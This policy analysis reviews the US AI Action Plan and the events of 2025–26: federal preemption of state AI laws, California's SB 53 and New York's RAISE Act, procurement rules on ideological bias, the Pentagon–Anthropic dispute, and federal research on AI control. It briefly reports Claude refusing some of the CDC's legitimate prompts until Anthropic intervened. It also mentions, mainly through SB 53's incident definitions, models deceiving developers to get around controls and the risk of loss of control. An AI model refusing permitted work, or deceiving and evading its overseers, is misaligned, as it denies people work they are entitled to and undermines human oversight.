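This is also its biggest omission for judging the plan. A regulator that enforced a minimum safety level on every team would change the outcome completely, at least for teams within its reach. Participants in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding one, and raised the possibility that a product needs some safety to work at all. Mowshowitz made a similar point about the plan: at present, "security is capability", because nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on. That is right for failures that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about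 a model that serves its customers well and also helps one of them make a pathogen.

### First reactions

Supporters of the administration assumed there was a race. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, wrote that "the freedom to innovate and invest is the key to winning", according to MeriTalk. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* reports that Meta and IBM also welcomed the plan. Meta liked its support for investment, and IBM's chief executive liked the priority it gave to open innovation.

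Anthropic praised the plan's measures on energy, its research into how models work and can be controlled, and its support for CAISI's testing. Many of the plan's recommendations matched what Anthropic had asked for in March. The company had three reservations: it wanted a national standard requiring developers to publish their safety tests, opposed blocking states from passing their own protections if the federal government failed to act, and wanted to keep the H20 chip out of China. Chief executive Dario Amodei later cited the company's public support for the plan, along with a $200 million defence agreement, when he defended its relations with the administration.

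More than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and civil-rights groups rejected the whole approach. They launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" on July 22, the day before the White House published its own (MLex, *Consumer protection, tech groups launch their own AI action plan*, 2025). They could not yet judge the text, so they were objecting to the agenda they expected and to the industry's part in shaping it. The launch statement from the AI Now Institute, one of the organisers, accuses the administration of setting up a "false choice between safety and innovation". The coalition was mostly concerned with harm that it says AI already does to workers, patients, children and people facing the police or immigration authorities. In its view, beating China would not fix this. The statement offered principles and left specific policies to the member groups, so it is hard to compare with the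 White House's 103 actions. *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), a response to the finished text from the privacy group EPIC, a coalition member, criticises the plan's focus on quick development and its pressure on state laws, about three weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on them.

Former Biden officials also criticized the plan. Jim Secreto, former chief of staff to Biden's Commerce Secretary, said it "abandons safeguards" that had let America lead without giving up security or public trust, according to Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025).

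Researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks were among the more pleased with the plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* explains that they had expected almost nothing after months of hostile rhetoric, but got research on controlling AI, a continuing role for CAISI, DNA screening and an endorsement of chip controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought people liked the plan because it treated safety and innovation as compatible. But Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called it "at best a start" and a missed opportunity to discuss loss of control.

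Mowshowitz thought both camps could applaud the plan because enthusiasts for fast development liked its tone and worriers liked its actions. His main complaint about the actions was that many had little force. He also found it strange that the White House wanted international bodies to promote innovation and made no mention of safety, when the purpose of common rules is to keep countries out of a race to the bottom. He later regretted not being harsher about the plan's rhetoric and the administration's wider policy.

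Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS made what is probably the most important objection to the race itself. They accepted that America had good security reasons to want to be ahead, but thought that focusing on China played down a possible "shared competitor", AI systems that no human controls. A race gives neither country a reason to deal with that danger if doing so means falling behind. They suggested that the two governments agree on shared guardrails, such as keeping models reasoning in ordinary human language, which makes them easier to monitor.

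Their colleague Jenny Marron noticed that all three executive orders released with the plan were about promoting and accelerating American AI, and none covered the plan's security measures. With budgets and staff shrinking, she expected that agencies would have to choose between tasks. Trump did not sign an order on government testing of frontier models until June 2026, almost a year after the plan's release.

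## Removing federal rules and discouraging state laws

The first of the plan's 30 headings is about removing red tape. Three of the five actions under it concern federal agencies' own rules and cases, and two concern the states. Once the reporting duty Biden imposed ended, the federal government had few rules on advanced AI left to remove, so most of the effort went into discouraging state laws. That effort probably helped weaken Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but it has not changed the two state laws that matter most for safety, in California and New York.

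### The five actions

OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. It needed no special power to do this, and it published the request in September 2025 and allowed a month for replies. The replies are not binding, and an agency that agrees with a complaint still has to change the rule itself.

Under the plan, OMB was to work with all agencies to revise or repeal anything that unnecessarily hinders AI, from regulations to guidance documents. The plan tied this work to a January 2025 executive order under which agencies must identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. A president can order this work, but an agency normally has to propose the change, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court before it repeals a regulation. It can withdraw guidance much faster. In December 2025 Trump said his administration had already updated federal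 rules "across sectors", according to the Federal Register, but he named none of them. The effort is more likely to matter in fields such as medicine and finance, where older rules also cover AI products, than for frontier models.

The action on state funding relies on agencies' discretion over their grants. The law authorizing each grant limits that discretion, which is presumably why the White House added "consistent with applicable law".

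The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, was to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The act lets the FCC override some state barriers to telecommunications, but a language model is hard to classify as a telecommunications service.

The last action was the easiest to carry out, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, can drop its own investigations and reopen its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The commission had objected under Biden that people could use the tool to write fake reviews, but under Trump it decided that the possibility of misuse was not enough and that the order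 unduly burdened innovation. The same reasoning would make it harder to hold developers responsible for tools that help people do more serious harm than writing fake reviews.

### Executive Order 14365, step by step

In the plan, the White House wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. Trump's order of December 11, 2025 was much more aggressive. He objected that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. The order has six working parts:

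1. **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.
2. **A list.** The Commerce Secretary had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws. It must at least cover laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.
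3. **Money.** States on the list are to lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allows. Other agencies must consider whether they can reserve grants for states that have no such laws or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce them during the grant.
4. **Disclosure.** Within 90 days of the list's publication, the FCC must begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
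5. **Deception.** The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
6. **Legislation.** Two of Trump's advisers had to draft a proposal for Congress.

The funding and disclosure steps both depend on the list. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) reported in early March that Commerce was expected to meet its deadline. In May, the law firm Jenner & Block (2026) wrote that the department still had not published the evaluation. Until it does, no state can lose broadband money for being on the list, and the FCC's 90 days do not begin.

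The broadband threat is large. Congress gave the programme $42.45 billion, and an estimated $21 billion or more will count as "non-deployment" money, which states would spend on something other than building networks (Bullock, 2025). In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the funding section had more potential to affect state legislation than any other part of the order. Smaller conservative states with many rural residents need the money. The threat is weakest in California and New York, which have the most important safety laws, because they can afford to refuse it.

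The order's exemptions apply only to its proposal to Congress, as Bullock points out. That proposal may not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and agencies could still withhold grants because of one.

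A draft that leaked in November attacked California's frontier-AI law by name and called catastrophic risk from AI "purely speculative". The version Trump signed contained neither passage. Bullock thought the change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target the California law.

### Why the order cannot override a state law

Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. Federal law here includes acts of Congress and agency regulations issued under them, but not a president's instructions to his own staff. To defeat a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or existing federal law.

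The order suggests two arguments for this. One is that a state law burdens trade between states too much, which courts treat as violating the Constitution's commerce clause even when Congress has not acted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument three months earlier. Bullock thinks the argument is weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such challenges generally fail unless a state deliberately favours its own businesses over outsiders, and the disputed AI laws don't do that.

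Supporters of the argument prefer a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, in which the court struck down an Arizona requirement to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. The court asked whether the burden on trade was "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. But it noted that the cantaloupe rule did not concern safety, where it had long accepted local regulation. To strike down New York's frontier-AI law under this test, a judge would have to decide that the law's safety benefits are small, and judges usually leave that judgement to legislatures.

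The other argument is that existing federal regulations already override the state laws. This is hard to show because so few federal AI regulations exist, and Bullock added that a company harmed by such a conflict could sue without the government's help.

The FTC has tried to establish that some state AI laws conflict with federal law. On July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. As Arnold & Porter (2026) explain, the commission would treat it as deceptive for a company to distort its system's answers towards goals it hasn't disclosed, when users reasonably expect something else. The FTC argues that if a state law forces a company to do this, the company cannot obey both laws, so the federal one prevails. The FTC (2026) gave as an example Colorado's AI law, which the state had replaced seven weeks before the proposal,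 and called such a law "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

Nearly all the responses to the FTC's theory were critical. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) objected that it assumes a model's outputs are neutral and reliable until a state interferes with them. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC has no authority to override state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that having the federal government judge which AI answers are accurate enough would violate free speech. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, had warned in March that the commission had little to base a statement on, because none of its consumer-protection cases about AI appeared to have produced a ruling on the merits. Tech Policy Press noted that an order meant to reduce regulation had led to a fairly aggressive theory for regulating models. Even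 a final policy statement would only announce how the FTC reads the law, and courts could disagree.

### The lawsuits

The December order singled out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions to take steps against discrimination. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24.

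The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. It used neither of the arguments the order suggested. The equal protection argument might work against a discrimination law, but it would not work against one that requires a company to publish its safety tests.

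Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already committed not to enforce the law for the time being, and he joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies cannot be penalized for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's injunction request, which the company had not yet filed.

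Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the old rules for "high-risk" systems. When an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone, the law requires transparency and documentation and gives that person certain rights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it. EPIC thought the change might leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over. But in October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was still on hold, while Weiser prepared rules for the new law and set a hearing for October 26.

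The federal campaign probably helped supporters of a narrower Colorado law, who were already winning. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) attributed the rewriting "in part" to pressure from the administration, but Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traces it to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and companies worried about cost. Polis had also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and his working group published its narrower version three weeks before xAI sued.

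It has done less well in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that "nudify" people by adding realistic intimate body parts to their pictures. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban restricts free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The judge refused to suspend the law on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day.

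AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge's two main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the ban is constitutional, so the ruling is a weak guide to how the appeal or later cases will go. The case supports Bullock's warning about the exemptions, since people also use such tools on pictures of children.

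*Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Justice Department set up another task force in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The department is preparing to punish misuse of AI under existing federal law while helping a developer challenge a state ban on one form of misuse.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

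California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting rule. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

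When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside testers. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

A California law covers loss of control, which the plan left out. It requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include physical harm caused by loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

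New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version, very similar to California's law, and signed it just over a week after Trump's order.

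| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same group |
| Must publish | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model |
| Must report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
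| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Both laws are stronger than the federal measures in that a state attorney general can take a company to court for breaking them. But neither sets a minimum level of safety. Each company writes its own framework and the state can punish it for not keeping to it, so a company with a weak framework has little to fear. The fines are also small for these firms, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Bullock called SB 53 "light-touch" because every frontier developer was already writing and publishing such protocols. The law's main value may be that a company can no longer quietly stop doing so when a competitor gets ahead.

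The federal effort has not overturned either law. Hochul signed New York's bill after the order, which suggests that the order did not deter the state, although the changes she obtained show that companies could weaken a state bill without federal help. The most direct threat to the two laws is the disclosure standard that the FCC is supposed to consider, because it would target the kind of reporting they require. The FCC would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models.

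### The March 2026 framework and Congress

Congress could settle the question, since it has clear power to override state laws on a product sold across the country. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent it the proposal the order had called for, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Recommendations*. The proposal would bar states from regulating the development of AI, which the White House considers an interstate matter, and from penalising developers for what other people illegally do with their models. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children, decide where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI.

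In exchange, the framework offered federal measures on children's safety, electricity bills, creators' rights and free speech. It opposed a new federal AI regulator. It contained little on catastrophic risk, mainly a recommendation that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. If Congress had passed it as written, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably have been preempted without an equivalent federal duty to replace them.

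Members of Congress have since offered more in return for preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. These requirements would replace at least part of what California requires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

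The draft covered laws on developing models, such as SB 53, whereas the Justice Department had challenged in court a Colorado law on how companies use AI and a Minnesota law on what an AI tool may produce.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again combined with preemption of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive regulatory framework (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

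Preemption now looks further away than it did in the summer. In early December 2026, Transformer described three major frontier-AI proposals in Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the administration will need their votes for any deal after January.

### Fifty sets of rules, or no binding rules

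The case for a single national rule starts with the fact that a company trains one model and offers it everywhere, so it can't easily make a separate version for each state. The strictest state can therefore end up setting the rule for the whole country, though people elsewhere had no vote on it. Compliance also takes lawyers, whom large companies can afford more easily than startups. From January 2027, a large developer may have to report the same serious incident to two state offices with different deadlines, and other states could add their own reporting requirements.

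HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* repeats the White House's figure of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. That figure exaggerates the problem, because most bills fail and many that pass have nothing to do with frontier models. Mills reported that Connecticut, for instance, now makes employers disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

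The burden on startups is also a poor argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because the revenue threshold exempts startups from most of the duties. It is a better argument against Colorado's original law, which applied to ordinary employers and lenders. California's emergency office can also let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's.

The argument for keeping the state laws is that they are the country's only binding safety rules for frontier developers. The White House's accord with six companies is voluntary, and a future president could revoke the June 2026 order on testing. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers could stop publishing their safety frameworks and would not have to report dangerous incidents to any government.

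State governments are not ideal for this work because they have no access to classified intelligence and would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The federal testers at CAISI are better placed to judge that. A national law that adopted California's duties, gave a federal agency the power to enforce them and only then overrode state laws would address most of the complaints on both sides. So far, the White House has asked Congress to override state laws without adopting those duties.

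## Rules for the government's own buying and use of AI

The federal government can influence AI companies without a new law by choosing what to buy. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to change its product, and if it sells the same model to everyone, its other customers get the change too.

How many users a contract condition affects depends on what the developer has to change to meet it. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a condition that affects training would probably affect every user. A developer can meet other conditions by giving the model different standing instructions (a "system prompt") for government users, or by supplying a separate version. Anthropic, for example, offers national security agencies a version of Claude called Claude Gov. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of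 the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

The administration has used its buying power mainly to demand ideological neutrality and, at the Pentagon, the freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose.

### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and indicates uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

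That last exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. Trump told OMB to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. A model with a political leaning could apparently comply if its developer were open about it.

OMB's guidance was due by November 20, 2025 and came out three weeks late. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

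- the policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, the kinds of output that safety filters block, or any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. It should avoid demanding the model's weights.

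Agencies should write the contract so that these requirements are "material" to eligibility and payment. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it refuses, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Removal could cost far more than a cheap chatbot licence if the agency has built other software on the model.

The guidance has large gaps. Agencies must revise an existing contract before they extend it, but have to do so sooner only where practicable. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that vendors can evaluate themselves. This criticism is fair, because nothing on the minimum list requires a test by the agency or an independent laboratory.

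The disclosures could still help with safety. Vought allowed agencies to use them more broadly when comparing bids, so an agency could prefer the vendor with better evidence about dangerous failures, though it isn't required to.

### Whether anyone can measure ideological bias

Some inaccuracies are easy to spot, such as the pictures cited in Trump's order, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, the Pope and Vikings. Answers to most political questions are harder to judge, and researchers have tried several ways of testing models on them.

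One way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it the questionnaires that people use to find out their own politics. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 chatbots, and most came out left of centre. Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that this method is fragile. Models gave different answers when the researchers reworded a question or let the models reply freely instead of making them choose from fixed options. Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so the free replies are better evidence of what users see.

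*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, instead asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to political questions. They saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models, and less of it when the researchers had told a model to be neutral. This suggests that a vendor could reduce perceived bias by instructing a model, without retraining it. But the study measures perception, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. All three studies also tested models that developers have since replaced.

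OMB gives the example of testing a model with pairs of prompts. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of gun control and another against it, then compare their quality and check whether the model refuses either request. This works fairly well for matters of opinion but badly when the evidence strongly favours one side, because a model that treats true and false claims equally would do well on neutrality and fail at truth-seeking.

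Testers can measure some kinds of unequal treatment, but no test can determine where the neutral point is. Under OMB's guidance, each agency chooses that point for its own contracts. An agency could use that discretion to punish answers its leaders dislike. CAISI has an easier task when it tests Chinese models for censorship because it can compare their answers with a known party line.

### NIST's risk framework

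In the plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, first published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (decide who is responsible), "map" (work out what a system will do and whom it could harm), "measure" (test it) and "manage" (act on the results).

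Most of the safety content in the 2023 text is separate from the three topics. The text recommends testing a system before use, protecting it against attack, monitoring it afterwards and having a way to switch it off if it doesn't work as intended. NIST could delete every mention of climate change without changing these recommendations.

The other two topics overlap more with safety. The passages on diversity also recommend teams with a range of professional expertise, which helps them spot risks that a group of similar engineers would miss. A model that presents false information as fact is unreliable whether or not anyone calls the result misinformation. The effect on safety therefore depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction.

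### Safeguards for high-impact uses

The stronger protections for the public are in M-25-21, an OMB memorandum issued before the plan (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). Its stated aim was to improve services while keeping "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy" (AGORA's copy of the memorandum). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, describes such memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that turn general principles into procedures.

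The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. A tool that decides who receives a disability benefit would normally count, but one that summarises meetings would not. Before using a high-impact system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects. Afterwards, the agency has to monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, ensure that a human can intervene, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to meet these requirements or stop using the systems.

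An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which is a weakness of the waiver process. Outsiders can check compliance mainly through these summaries and the agencies' annual lists of AI uses, both of which the agencies write themselves.

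The memorandum is easier on agencies than Biden's version but keeps much of its structure. Officials presented it mostly as a way to speed up adoption. In *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' widening gap in adopting AI on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

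### Shared purchasing tools

The plan calls for the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, to create a "procurement toolbox". Any agency could use it to choose among several models that meet privacy and transparency laws, adapt them, and see how other agencies use AI. In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try out models from different developers. It also made deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to get their models at very low prices.

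Shared tools could improve safety, because one competent team can check a model once for every agency. They also make it easier to impose a single condition on all agencies or to cut off one supplier everywhere. When Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, GSA was among those that ordered their removal.

OMB planned a shared repository of best practices and sample contract terms, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Without those lessons, one agency could repeat another's mistakes.

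### Military and intelligence use

The plan's five actions for the Defense Department are mostly about using more AI. The department is to train its workforce, turn military colleges into centres of AI research, and arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency. It is also to start scoping a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, which could improve safety if tests there reveal failures before soldiers depend on a system.

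The action on automation carries more risk. The department is to list the tasks it most wants to automate and, once AI does one successfully, permanently switch that task to AI "as quickly as practicable". Staff who no longer do a task may lose the ability to notice mistakes or take over. The White House wrote that military AI must be "secure and reliable", but none of the five actions defines how reliable it must be.

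OMB's rules on bias don't bind national security systems, which come under separate policies. Trump added to these in June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). An older policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and because it is a directive rather than a statute, the department can change it without Congress. This is partly why limits written into private contracts became important in 2026.

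### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its model.

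In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company.

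The two sides disagreed more about who decides what the military does than about what it should do. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written for AI's capabilities. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about a person, and AI could combine such records for millions of people at once.

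Amodei's argument about reliability is a stronger one for a developer to make than his argument about surveillance, because a developer knows its model's failures best. Surveillance is more a matter for Congress, though Congress had not settled it. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates too much operational uncertainty. That is a reasonable concern about a system the military depends on and a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to defence.

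Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. The courts reached opposite results:

| | District court, California (August 27, 2026) | Appeals court, Washington (September 25, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A procurement law for defence systems, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The government had no articulable reason to expect sabotage | Yes. A company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive |
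| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down this label and the wider bans | Let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found that the Pentagon's continued negotiations with Anthropic after labelling it were inconsistent with fear of sabotage. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

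The appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but reasoned that it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military needs new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covers deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

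Her warning is the main safety concern. If the label stands, a developer that thinks its model is too unreliable for some military task has a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The public would also find this silence hard to notice. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

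The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group that included Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan's main drafter.

The Pentagon has not waited for the courts to finish. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion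 remains in force. Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to use Claude again but does not require them to.

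## Federal research on AI safety and the testing of models

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody, including Anthropic, can confirm a claim like that just by looking inside the model. The White House conceded in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know broadly how a language model produces text, but they often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, so they struggle to predict what it will do.

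The plan calls for research into how models work and for tests of what they do. Much more is public about the tests, most of which CAISI runs, than about the research. But the government became more secretive about the tests during 2026.

### Research into how models work

The plan's research actions cover three fields. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly in unfamiliar conditions or when someone tries to trick it. Control means keeping a model from doing serious harm even if it doesn't behave as its developer intended.

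The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, was to launch a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. OSTP was to prioritise the same fields in its next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending. Several agencies were also to organise a hackathon in which people from American universities would look for security flaws and other weaknesses in AI systems.

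DARPA was a sensible choice because it had run programmes on explaining AI decisions and protecting AI systems from deception. But a military sponsor might care more about whether a model resists an enemy's tricks than whether it would deceive its own developer, though some of the same research would help with both.

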